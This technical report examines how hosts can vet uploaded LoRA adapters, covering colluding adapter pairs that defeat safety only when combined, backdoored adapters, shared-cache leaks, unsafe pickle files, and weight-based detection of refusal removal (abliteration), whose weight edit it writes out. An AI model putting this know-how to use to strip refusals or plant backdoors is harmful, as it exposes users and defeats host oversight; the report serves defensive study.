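### Approved alone, unsafe together

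A host can also apply two adapters to one request by adding both changes to the base weights:

h = W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x

Combining adapters produces a model that the host may never have tested. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) made pairs of adapters that each looked harmless and useful alone, and tried them on three small open models. The models complied with none of the harmful requests in one standard test set when either adapter was used alone, but with 80% to 100% of them when both were used, depending on the model and on which classifier judged the replies. The requests needed no trigger or special wording. The models' general knowledge scores hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the problem.

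When Ding paired either adapter with an unrelated harmless one, the models remained about as safe as with the harmless adapter alone. The danger was specific to the pair, so a host couldn't have found it by testing each adapter with a standard partner. Ding built these adapters deliberately, so the results show that such pairs can exist but don't indicate how often customers upload them.

Combining adapters can also cause accidental damage. *LoRI* (2025) merged ordinary adapters for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety, and found that performance fell substantially, especially in code generation and safety. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) started with four adapters that had each passed an audit. Adding them one after another cut the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, while a method that added them at half strength gave a score of 70.5%.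 An approval for a combination must therefore record each adapter's strength as well as its revision.

A backdoored adapter can remain unsafe after it is merged with a clean one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which the merged adapter kept its backdoor and still did its ordinary task well.

A host can't test every combination of adapters in advance. A hundred adapters make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At a minute per test, the pairs alone would take about three and a half days. Ten thousand adapters make nearly 50 million pairs, which would take about 95 years to test at the same rate.

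A host only needs to test the combinations of adapters that customers actually use. It sees every request, so it can hold back a new combination until it has tested it. It could also ask the customer to merge the adapters and upload the result, which it would then treat as a single new adapter. The problem is harder for a public repository, because people download its files and combine them on their own machines.

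Many hosts can avoid the issue by allowing only one adapter per request, which seems to be the normal arrangement for text. KServe and vLLM select an adapter by a single name in the request, SGLang takes one adapter name for each input, and W&B's customers give an adapter's address. It is unconfirmed whether the other hosts compared earlier let customers combine adapters. Requests to image services, however, can combine them. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 20.7% of requests to a working image generator used one adapter and 1.6% used several. About one in fourteen of the requests that used any adapter therefore involved a combination that the host would need to check.

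### Caches that mix up adapters

As a model reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each piece of text, and it uses them again for every word it writes. Serving software stores these numbers in a KV cache and can reuse them, instead of computing them again, if a later request begins with the same text. This often happens when an application puts the same long instructions before every question.

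An adapter changes the keys and values, so the insurer's stored numbers are wrong for the law firm even if both prompts begin identically. Song and colleagues found that vLLM keeps adapters apart in the cache on each machine. Many hosts also add a larger cache that several machines share. Song and colleagues examined three programs that connect vLLM to a shared cache, and all three looked up entries by the text and basic details of the model, but not by the adapter. The second customer's adapter then continued from numbers that the first customer's adapter had produced, and the software raised no error.

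Song and colleagues trained one adapter to label reviews as positive or negative and another to give the opposite labels. On 100 short reviews, the second adapter's accuracy on its own task fell from 94% to 64% when it worked from the first one's cached numbers. This is close to a worst case, because the two adapters disagreed about every answer. When a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared a cache on the same kind of task, accuracy remained at 94%. The insurer and the law firm might see only an odd phrase now and then, which could make the fault hard to notice.

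Song and colleagues measured accuracy rather than refusals. A useful further test would be whether a faulty cache could let another customer's adapter, one that removes safety behaviour, weaken the insurer's refusals. If so, a harmful adapter would affect people who never chose to use it.

It is unclear how often such mix-ups happen in practice. Song and colleagues tested two versions of a model that differed in numerical precision, and between 1.5% and 83.5% of requests received the wrong stored numbers, depending on how they arranged the traffic. They had no records from a real host to show where in this range its rate falls.

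SGLang 0.5.20 separates adapters in its shared cache by name and storage path. When Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights at the same path, SGLang reused the old revision's cached values for all 5,376 stored tokens (pieces of text) at the start of the prompts. Including the adapter's content hash in the cache lookup fixed this too. A host that already computes the hash for its approvals can use the same hash for the cache.

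### Caches that leak prompts

A shared cache can also reveal what another customer has asked. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sooner a reply begins when part of the prompt is already in the cache. Anyone who guesses the opening of someone else's prompt may learn from a fast reply that the guess was right. The difference is easiest to see with large models, long shared openings and lightly loaded servers. Under heavy load, waiting times hide it.

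vLLM added a defence after researchers reported this leak, which is listed as CVE-2025-46570 in the public register of security flaws. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, a request can carry a value called a salt, and only requests with the same salt share stored numbers. The salt is optional, and the connecting software that Song and colleagues examined dropped both the salt and the adapter's identity. An observer on a different machine could then pick a customer's prompt out of 100 candidates 93% of the time.

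Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates its cache by organization, Anthropic by workspace, Azure OpenAI by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. Any of these divisions would keep the insurer and the law firm from sharing a cache. Pennas and colleagues also report that vLLM does not separate its cache by default, and Song and colleagues mention a commercial service whose documentation describes a single cache with no isolation between customer accounts.

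According to *Mirage* (2026), giving each user a separate cache ends the timing leaks between users but loses the savings on shared text. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured that loss in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* and proposed SafeKV, which shares only text that a classifier labels as free of private information. CacheSolidarity, the system from Pennas and colleagues, restricts a cache entry once a second user has reused it.

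| Defence | Measured cost | Remaining leak between users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | First word 2.3–8.9% later on Llama 2 13B and 8.3–38.9% later on Llama 2 70B | None through this cache |
| SafeKV | Up to 40.58% less added delay than separate caches | About 3% of prompts with private data |
| CacheSolidarity | Within 5–10% of full sharing | About 4% of prompts with private data |

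The figures for remaining leaks come from Pennas and colleagues, who rebuilt SafeKV from its description because its code was not public. They concede that only full separation is reliable when a host needs absolute security.

These drawbacks matter less for hosts of private adapters. The insurer and the law firm have different adapters, so they can't correctly reuse each other's stored numbers, and the host already has to keep those numbers separate to give correct answers. The extra delay falls on customers who use the plain base model or the same published adapter.

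Correct separation takes more storage. When Song and colleagues added the missing details to the cache lookup, speed changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the ordinary variation between runs. But storing the same twelve prompt openings for four configurations took 856 MB, whereas the faulty cache had used 214 MB for all four. When they held the cache to a fixed size and it filled up, the wait for the first word rose from 0.024 to 0.065 seconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. A host should therefore plan its storage around the number of adapters in use.

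### Uploaded files as untrusted input

An adapter can do harm as soon as the host loads it. Older weights files, often ending in .bin, use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and loading it can run any code its maker put there. On a shared server, hostile code might reach other customers' prompts and adapters. Safetensors files hold only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so loading one doesn't run any code from the uploader.

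For this reason, AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* strongly recommends safetensors for imported models. According to its guide, KServe accepts adapters in either safetensors or pickle format, which may suit a company that serves only its own adapters. A host that takes files from strangers should refuse pickle files or convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine before loading them.

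The smaller files in an upload need care too. Chat templates are usually written in Jinja, a small programming language, so the host runs uploaded code each time it formats a conversation. It should run the template in a restricted environment with no access to files or the network. Since a template can also change the model's behaviour, it belongs in the approved revision along with the weights. Some configuration files can tell the loading software to use extra Python code for an unusual kind of model. A host that accepts only architectures it already supports can refuse to run this code. Before setting aside memory, the host should also check that the rank in the settings file matches the actual size of the matrices.

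### Dedicated deployments and published adapters

A customer can pay for a dedicated deployment, with GPUs that serve nobody else. Other customers' adapters then don't compete for its memory, and hostile code in the customer's files can harm fewer people. But the deployment may still use a cache that the host shares across machines. Song and colleagues found about the same loss of accuracy, from 94% to 60%, when adapters were merged into full models, so separate copies of the weights don't help if the cache mixes them up.

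Dedicated GPUs also don't prevent harmful answers. A model whose safety training has been removed gives the same answers on its own hardware as in a shared batch, so the host has the same reasons to test it.

Customers who deploy someone else's published adapter also depend on what the publisher does later. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) treats vetting adapters as a supply-chain problem because people routinely share them through open repositories. If the insurer carefully tests and deploys a published adapter for writing polite letters, and the host then automatically installs the publisher's next revision, the insurer's tests no longer apply. The host should keep each customer on the revision that customer chose until they accept a new one. If the publisher recommends using the adapter with another, the host should test that pair first, since Ding expects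 anyone who publishes a harmful pair to encourage people to use the two together.

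## What can a host learn from an adapter's weights alone?

A host can analyse an adapter's weights before approving it, without running the model. For a small model this takes less than a second, and the host doesn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger. Several researchers have separated harmful adapters from harmless ones perfectly this way, but only among adapters they had made themselves. When they changed the base model, the rank or the training method, some of these detectors failed. A host can use the weights to decide which uploads to examine more closely, but they aren't yet enough evidence to approve or reject a stranger's adapter.

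### Turning ΔW into a few numbers

Most detectors start by reducing ΔW to a few measurements, called features. Suppose two adapters change the same matrix, and each change has three nonzero singular values: 8, 1 and 1 for the first adapter, and 4, 3 and 3 for the second.

| Feature | Calculation | 8, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (Frobenius norm) | Square root of the sum of the squares | 8.12 | 5.83 |
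| Top share | Largest value divided by the sum | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, where p is each value's share of the sum | 0.64 | 1.09 |

Entropy measures how evenly the change is spread across its directions. For the values 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64. Three equal values would give the maximum, ln 3 = 1.10, so the change in the adapter with an entropy of 1.09 is spread almost equally across its three directions.

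Only the size depends on how strongly the customer applies the adapter. Doubling the scale α turns 8, 1 and 1 into 16, 2 and 2, which doubles the size but doesn't change the top share or the entropy.

A backdoor often teaches the model one simple rule, such as to output a certain word whenever the trigger appears. Such a rule may need only one strong direction, while writing good claims letters probably needs many. If so, backdoored adapters should have a high top share and a low entropy, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

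The calculation takes little compute because the host never has to decompose the full matrix. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard shortcut that factors B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. For a rank-16 adapter, R₁ and R₂ are only 16 by 16. Their product R₁R₂ᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA, so the host can compute those values from a matrix of 256 numbers instead of one with nearly 17 million.

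Each singular value also comes with a pair of directions, which the features in the table ignore. Written out,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. When an input x arrives, the first term contributes σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁. The number v₁ᵀx measures how much of the pattern v₁ the input contains, and u₁ is what the adapter adds to the output in response. In an idealized version of the insurer's adapter, v₁ would pick up claims letters and u₁ would push the reply towards the firm's usual tone.

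Two adapters can have the same singular values, and therefore the same size, top share and entropy, but completely different directions. For example, one could be trained to produce claims letters and the other phishing emails. A detector can compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The comparison is meaningful only between adapters for the same base model, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's.

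### Early methods

*Watch the Weights* (2025) presented WeightWatch, a method that uses these directions to monitor or steer a model. It builds on an earlier finding that safety training changes a model's activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference. WeightWatch takes the top k output directions (u₁, u₂ and so on) from two matrices in each layer, so a model with L layers yields 2kL directions, or 640 for 32 layers and k = 10. The method treats these directions as the main behaviours that fine-tuning introduced.

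WeightWatch needs no labelled examples of bad adapters, and it also works on a complete checkpoint if the host has a trusted reference to subtract. But the host can't tell from a list of 640 directions which ones are harmful. It would have to run the model and see which prompts activate them, so the method seems better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving an upload.

*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier of the same name, trained on labelled adapters, and PADBench, a library of clean and backdoored adapters. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) The classifier needs only a new adapter's parameters to check it for backdoors. It also detected backdoors when the attack, rank or fine-tuning method was absent from its training data, and it withstood several attempts at evasion.

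These results are encouraging, although the adapters came from the researchers' own library. *Z-PEFT* (2026) reports that PADBench contains 13,300 adapters from several model families, with triggers that include inserted sentences and particular sentence structures. The paper compares its own detector with PEFTGuard and one other detector on an attack left out of the training set, and it also tests on a rank that the training set lacked. This design is sensible for a host because a host can't list in advance every attack an uploader might use.

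Like many of these studies, PADBench is limited to each adapter's query and value matrices, two of the four main matrices in a layer's attention mechanism. A detector trained on it can't learn to recognize changes elsewhere in the network.

### Perfect scores on three small models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested a simpler detector on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they trained 400 clean adapters on ordinary tasks such as coding and answering questions, and 100 with backdoors. All had rank 16 and changed the four attention matrices of a single layer. For each matrix, the researchers computed the size, the largest singular value, the top share, the entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest. They then used logistic regression to combine these 20 numbers into a score, a weighted sum whose weights are learned.

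The researchers then tested the detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones for each of the three models, and it classified all of them correctly.

No single feature was good enough. Size was the weakest, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61 on the adapters used for calibration. Top share reached 0.75 to 0.83, which fits the idea that a backdoor needs only one strong direction. The best feature was top share on Qwen, kurtosis on Llama and entropy on Gemma. For some features, a high value could point to a backdoor on one model and to a clean adapter on another. The researchers therefore trained a separate detector for each base model.

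On Llama, the weights sometimes revealed what the backdoor did, which was to make the model write "HACKED". The researchers ranked words by how much the strongest direction of one matrix raised their likelihood, then looked for variants of "HACK" in the top 20. Clean adapters had none. With the most heavily poisoned adapters, the first variant ranked fifth on average, but with the most lightly poisoned ones, the top 20 usually contained none. A host could learn a lot from a word like this, but a backdoor that approves bad insurance claims might not produce anything so obvious.

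The test adapters closely resembled the ones used for calibration. Both sets contained the same two triggers, a rare string of letters and an ordinary-looking phrase, at the same levels of poisoning. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector recognizes further examples of the two backdoors used to calibrate it. The researchers also assumed that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, and they describe robustness against attackers who are trying to as an open problem.

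### The signal disappears on a larger model

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into a model's input. The backdoored versions labelled an injection as harmless if the trigger came before it. On ordinary prompts they were about as accurate as the clean versions, at around 95%, so a customer's usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

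These adapters changed 196 matrices across all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix, and calculated how much the 196 sizes varied. This variation perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones. Lelle repeated the analysis on two other models. The table gives the AUROC for the variation in size and for the average size.

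| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | Variation in size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the 7B model, none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. This was because changing the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples, altered the weights' sizes more than adding a backdoor did. The backdoors shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the 7B model. More clean adapters would not have helped, because the clean and backdoored adapters overlapped almost completely.

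Even on the smaller model, where the result was perfect, the lowest-scoring backdoored adapter was only about 1% above the highest-scoring clean one.

The threshold also failed when the rank changed. Lelle set it using rank-16 adapters for the 1.5B model. At rank 8, it missed all three backdoored adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged all three clean ones. This problem is easier to fix, because the host can read an adapter's rank from the shape of its matrices and set a threshold for each rank. With separate thresholds, the same statistic worked again.

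Lelle and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reached different conclusions about which features of an adapter's weights reveal a backdoor. In Lelle's adapters, size was the best guide, and measures of how far one direction dominated did little better than guessing, at 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The difference may arise because they changed a single layer and taught the model to write a fixed word, while Lelle changed every layer and taught the model to give a wrong label. A host doesn't know which kind of backdoor an adapter might contain, so it can't know which feature to trust.

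A detector's success may also depend on which part of the network it examines. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In Lelle's backdoored adapters for the 1.5B model, the changes to feed-forward matrices were 2% to 3% larger than in clean adapters, while the changes to attention matrices were 0.4% to 1.4% larger. Lelle also ran a backdoored adapter while replacing some of its internal signals with those of a clean one. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%. The experiment used only one adapter of each kind, but it suggests that detectors limited to attention matrices could miss the part of the network most important to the backdoor.

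### Probing the same adapters

Lelle also tested the adapters by running them, putting 21 different phrases in front of known injections and measuring how often each phrase made the adapter label the injections harmless. An adapter was suspect if one phrase worked much better than the average, or if many phrases worked a little.

On the 1.5B model, these probes perfectly separated the 4 clean adapters from the 30 backdoored ones, even after Lelle removed the trigger from the list. The list still included similar phrases. The trigger cited one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, and the backdoor also responded to citations of others in the series. When Lelle removed all the similar phrases too, the AUROC fell to between 0.91 and 0.93, and the probes missed 4 or 5 of the 30 backdoored adapters. The weight statistic caught all the ones they missed, so it was worth using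 both on this model.

The probes transferred to other models better than the weight statistics did. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, they correctly sorted one clean and six backdoored adapters for the 7B model, and one clean and three backdoored adapters for Llama. But the Llama adapters behaved differently despite being trained on the same data. They responded to almost any prompt that began with the trigger's first word, "per", including a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory". Several of the standard probes happened to begin that way, which made the Llama backdoors easier to detect.

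The method depends heavily on whether the probes happen to resemble the trigger. Lelle trained three more adapters on the 1.5B model with a longer trigger made mostly of common words, and their backdoors responded only to close variants of it. When the probes included no such variants, the gap between the best phrase and the average was no larger for two of the three than for a clean adapter. The clean adapter's gap was also slightly above the original threshold, so a host relying on the gap would have flagged it by mistake.

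### Can the weights show what an adapter was trained for?

A host would like to know what an adapter does, as well as whether it contains a backdoor. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten were healthy adapters, trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six learned to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul made most of the others by steering, which involved calculating a direction from the model's activations and writing it into the adapter without training.

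A classifier perfectly separated every pair of these groups, including the harmful and unhelpful DPO adapters. It relied mainly on direction, measured by the cosine similarity between an adapter's leading directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Direction features had about 10 times as much weight as features like entropy, and about 30 times as much as size. In a small pilot, size alone was not enough to distinguish the two kinds of DPO adapter, because it mostly reflected how long training lasted.

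The test sets contained only two to five adapters from each group. The DPO adapters also used the same settings and random seed. Within a group, they differed mainly in the number of training steps, so a test adapter could differ from one in the classifier's training set only by having been trained for slightly more or fewer steps.

Paul trained the healthy adapters by imitation and the harmful ones by DPO, so the classifier may have learned to tell the training methods apart. If so, it would flag a harmless adapter that the insurer trained with DPO to learn which of two letters is more polite.

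Paul applied a detector trained on DPO adapters to the steering adapters, and it scored every steering adapter below every DPO adapter, which Paul reports as an AUROC of 0.00. Both groups were altered adapters, so the result doesn't directly measure how the steering adapters ranked against healthy ones, but Paul concludes that such a detector would pass steering adapters as safe. A host could in theory reverse a detector that is always wrong, but it would first have to know that the upload came from steering.

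The problem may be smaller than this failure suggests. The steering adapters made the model produce incoherent text at every strength that Paul tried, so a customer would have little use for them. It is unclear whether working adapters from other training methods would also evade the detector. Paul suggests calibrating a separate detector for each known method and using a general check for anything unusual as a fallback.

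### Reading the subject of an image adapter

The strongest evidence that direction reveals an adapter's purpose comes from image models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a detector meant to find adapters for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without generating any. The detector reads only u₁, the leading output direction, from each of a set of attention matrices. A simple model explains why it uses u₁. If an adapter has learned one subject, v₁ represents the cue that calls up that subject, and u₁ represents what the adapter adds to the picture. Renaming the trigger word should then change v₁ but leave u₁ about the same.

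One experiment used 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one subject from one of seven categories, including faces, birds, textures and landscapes. The detector identified the category with an AUROC of 0.976, about as well as a method that runs the model on random noise. With only the sizes of the updates, the AUROC was 0.850. But when the detector had to name one category, it was right only about 76% of the time, averaged over the categories.

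This experiment avoids one of the weaknesses in Paul's design. Africa and colleagues randomly varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer across adapters, and found that they could not identify any of these settings from u₁. The detector had therefore learned the subject of the pictures rather than how the adapter was trained.

The researchers used the age of people in the pictures as a legal stand-in for part of what makes CSAM adapters harmful. The detector distinguished adapters trained on the faces of children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. For adapters trained on a mixture of adult and child faces, the score rose steadily with the proportion of children. When the subject appeared only after a trigger word, the AUROC fell to 0.83 but was still 0.96 for children.

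Adding random noise to the weights, rescaling them or storing them at lower precision hardly affected the result. Africa and colleagues also found two ways to evade the detector that worked moderately well, so a skilled uploader could get past it. They withheld the details of both methods.

Searching for unusual adapters could not replace labelled examples. A general novelty detector identified adapters trained on textures with an AUROC of 0.96, but did no better than guessing, at 0.49, on those trained on faces of different ages. This casts some doubt on Paul's suggested fallback, since an adapter can be harmful without looking unusual.

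### Why real uploads are harder

A host would need a separate set of adapters for each base model it serves, including any it adds later. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 per model for calibration. At that rate, a host with 20 base models would have to train 10,000 adapters, a fifth of them with backdoors. If each of three common ranks needed its own set, the total would be 30,000.

Real adapters also vary more than the ones in these experiments. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site. Where they could determine the rank, slightly under half had rank 16, the value that Lelle mainly used, as did Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. About a fifth changed no attention matrices, so a detector that examines only those matrices could not assess them. Text adapters may follow a different pattern, but a text-model host could survey its own uploads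 in the same way.

Choosing the right detector for each training method would be difficult too. In the same survey, only 21% of adapters came with a detailed training record. Another 45% had records that listed little more than the base model, the length of the training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also edit these records, so a dishonest uploader could choose which detector the host applies.

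The false positive rate is very uncertain because the tests included few clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues saw no false alarms among 50 clean adapters for each model. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, a host would get about 600 false alarms from 10,000 clean uploads.

Lelle's figures are weaker still, because Lelle set the threshold just above the scores of the four clean adapters and then reported no false alarms among the same four. A fifth clean adapter, trained the same way with a new seed, would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four. Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small and that more examples could raise the threshold.

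Africa and colleagues ran a better test of false alarms by applying the age detector to 627 adapters that had nothing to do with faces. It made no confident mistakes, which suggests that the true rate of such mistakes on unrelated adapters is below about 0.5%.

### Detecting a change is not detecting harm

The age detector's main difficulty would be with harmless adapters that depict children, such as one trained to illustrate a picture book or make birthday cards from family photographs. The detector should flag these, because they do contain children. A CSAM adapter combines children with sexual content, and Africa and colleagues could not lawfully test that combination. They suggest using the detector's confidence to decide which adapters people should review first.

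Paul's results show the same gap in text models. The detector gave nearly all the DPO adapters a score close to 1, whether they had learned to prefer harmful answers or unhelpful ones. Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. Models with harmful adapters complied 27% of the time, compared with 11% for those with healthy adapters. Models with unhelpful adapters complied 15% of the time, a rise too small to meet the standard Paul had set in advance. A host would have seen equally alarming scores for the harmful and unhelpful adapters, even though the unhelpful ones had little effect on compliance with harmful requests.

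Across 24 adapters, the detector's score and the rate of harmful compliance had a rank correlation of 0.72. This correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups, since the healthy adapters all scored near 0 and the DPO adapters near 1. A host could not use the score to tell a slightly harmful adapter from a very harmful one.

A weight detector can also flag a backdoor that doesn't work. Lelle trained three adapters for the 1.5B model on so few poisoned examples that the trigger had no more effect than on a clean adapter, yet all three exceeded the weight threshold. A host might reasonably want to know about an attempted backdoor, but a flagged adapter might equally come from an honest customer with a few bad examples in the data. Lelle ran the probes on one of the three adapters, and they did not flag it, which is the correct result if the host is checking whether the model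 will do harm.

Missing a harmful adapter is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one. In the experiment Stanford HAI described, training on ten harmful examples overrode a model's safeguards. Those ten examples could easily change the weights less than the insurer's 12,000 letters, so a host that looked for large changes might block the insurer and let the harmful adapter through. Refusal removal is a partial exception because a host can look for a specific direction, although finding it raises other problems.

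### Which uploads to examine first

A weight score is most useful for choosing which adapters to test further. At less than a second per adapter, a host could score 10,000 small-model uploads in under three hours on one ordinary processor core. It could then run longer tests on the highest scorers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how many harmful adapters the score misses. Over time, the host would also collect real uploads with known test results, which would make a better calibration set than adapters made in a laboratory.

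A host would find it hard to justify refusing an adapter because of its score alone. The insurer couldn't do much with a message that its adapter's top share was 0.8 and the entropy was too low. A failed behavioural test at least produces a bad answer that the customer can read and try to correct.

A host could also compare each new revision of an adapter with the previous one. The two would share a base model and usually a rank, and the customer would probably train them in much the same way, so the comparison would avoid much of the calibration problem. If the insurer's weekly update suddenly pointed in a new direction, the host could repeat its full set of tests before serving it. None of these studies compared revisions, and a new random seed might change the directions even if the letters were the same. A host could measure that variation with little compute by training the same adapter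 several times with different seeds.

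## Can a host detect that refusal has been removed?

A host can usually detect that refusal has been removed if it has a trusted copy of the base model. Removing refusals by editing a model's weights (abliteration) leaves a simple pattern in ΔW. It also changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model reads a prompt. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined the two signs and detected 90% of models with refusals removed, in families not used to set the threshold. The same test flagged 11% of harmless models, so most alarms would be false at a host where few uploads have had their refusals removed.

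### The refusal direction

A direction in a model's activations is a pattern across the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The pattern can be strong, weak or absent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depends heavily on one such pattern in 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers erased this direction from a model's activations, the model answered many harmful requests that it had refused before. When they added the direction, the model refused harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

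Erasing a direction while a model runs requires control of the serving software, which a host's customers don't have. But Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time edit to the weights has exactly the same effect, and the edited file runs on any host like an ordinary model.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

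An edit that removes refusal may only partly work under the conditions in which a host tests it. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B in this way and tried it on 159 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 23% of them with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines, and on 80% without that prompt. The customer chooses the system prompt, so a host that tested only with the default one could badly underestimate how often the model will comply with harmful requests.

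### The trace in the weights

Write r for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and W for a weight matrix whose output goes into the activations. Abliteration replaces W with

W′ = W − rrᵀW

The edit subtracts rrᵀW, the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. For example, if W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]] and r = (1, 0), the top row of W produces the output along r, so the edit sets that row to zero and leaves the bottom row unchanged. The input (1, 1) gives (3, 3) before the edit and (0, 3) after it.

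A host with the original W can subtract the two matrices:

W − W′ = [[2, 1], [0, 0]]

This difference has rank one, since its singular values are about 2.24 and 0, so the whole change acts along a single direction. It follows from the algebra that abliteration changes a matrix of any size in this way, apart from rounding. Backdoors left such a concentrated change only in some experiments.

Hurtado measures it with the share of the change's energy in its top direction, a statistic that builds on *Watch the Weights*:

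E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The top share used by the backdoor detectors is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them. E₁ squares the values first, which gives the largest one more weight. For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, E₁ is 64/66 = 0.97. For 4, 3 and 3, it is 16/34 = 0.47, and for the edit above, it is 1.

A high E₁ shows that the change was concentrated, but not that it removed refusal. Any other rank-one edit would also score 1.

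### One direction or several?

Later research found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime and hate speech, of questions with missing information, and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

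The directions differed less in their effects. When Joad and colleagues pushed a model along any of them, it refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A model without its safety direction may therefore still say that it can't book a flight, but that isn't evidence that its safety training is intact.

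How much refusal is concentrated in one direction may depend on how the developer trained the model to refuse. In a case study of one OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked this concentration to refusals that begin with much the same words. More varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove by abliteration. If developers vary the openings, newer models will be safer, but a detector that measures only one direction may miss more of the changes made to them.

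### Combining two signals

Hurtado's second signal is the activation gap. The host runs harmful and harmless requests through the uploaded model and measures how far apart the two groups lie, on average, along the refusal direction. It does the same with the trusted reference and divides:

ρ = gap in the upload / gap in the reference

ρ is near 1 when refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as refusal disappears, because the model no longer separates the two groups along that direction. Dividing by the reference's gap lets the host compare model families whose activations have different scales. Hurtado used 500 pairs of requests, matching each harmless request to a harmful one by topic and opening verb so that the gap would reflect refusal rather than subject matter.

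The two signals tend to miss different models. Removing refusal along several directions may lower ρ only partway, because ρ measures only one direction. Such edits are still concentrated enough to give a high E₁. An honest customer's concentrated edit also gives a high E₁, but should leave ρ near 1.

Hurtado combines ρ and E₁ by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from the average of a comparison group, then adding the two. For example, a group might have an average ρ of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an average E₁ of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

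| Upload | ρ | E₁ | Score from ρ | Score from E₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abliteration | 0 | 0.9 | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Removal along several directions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
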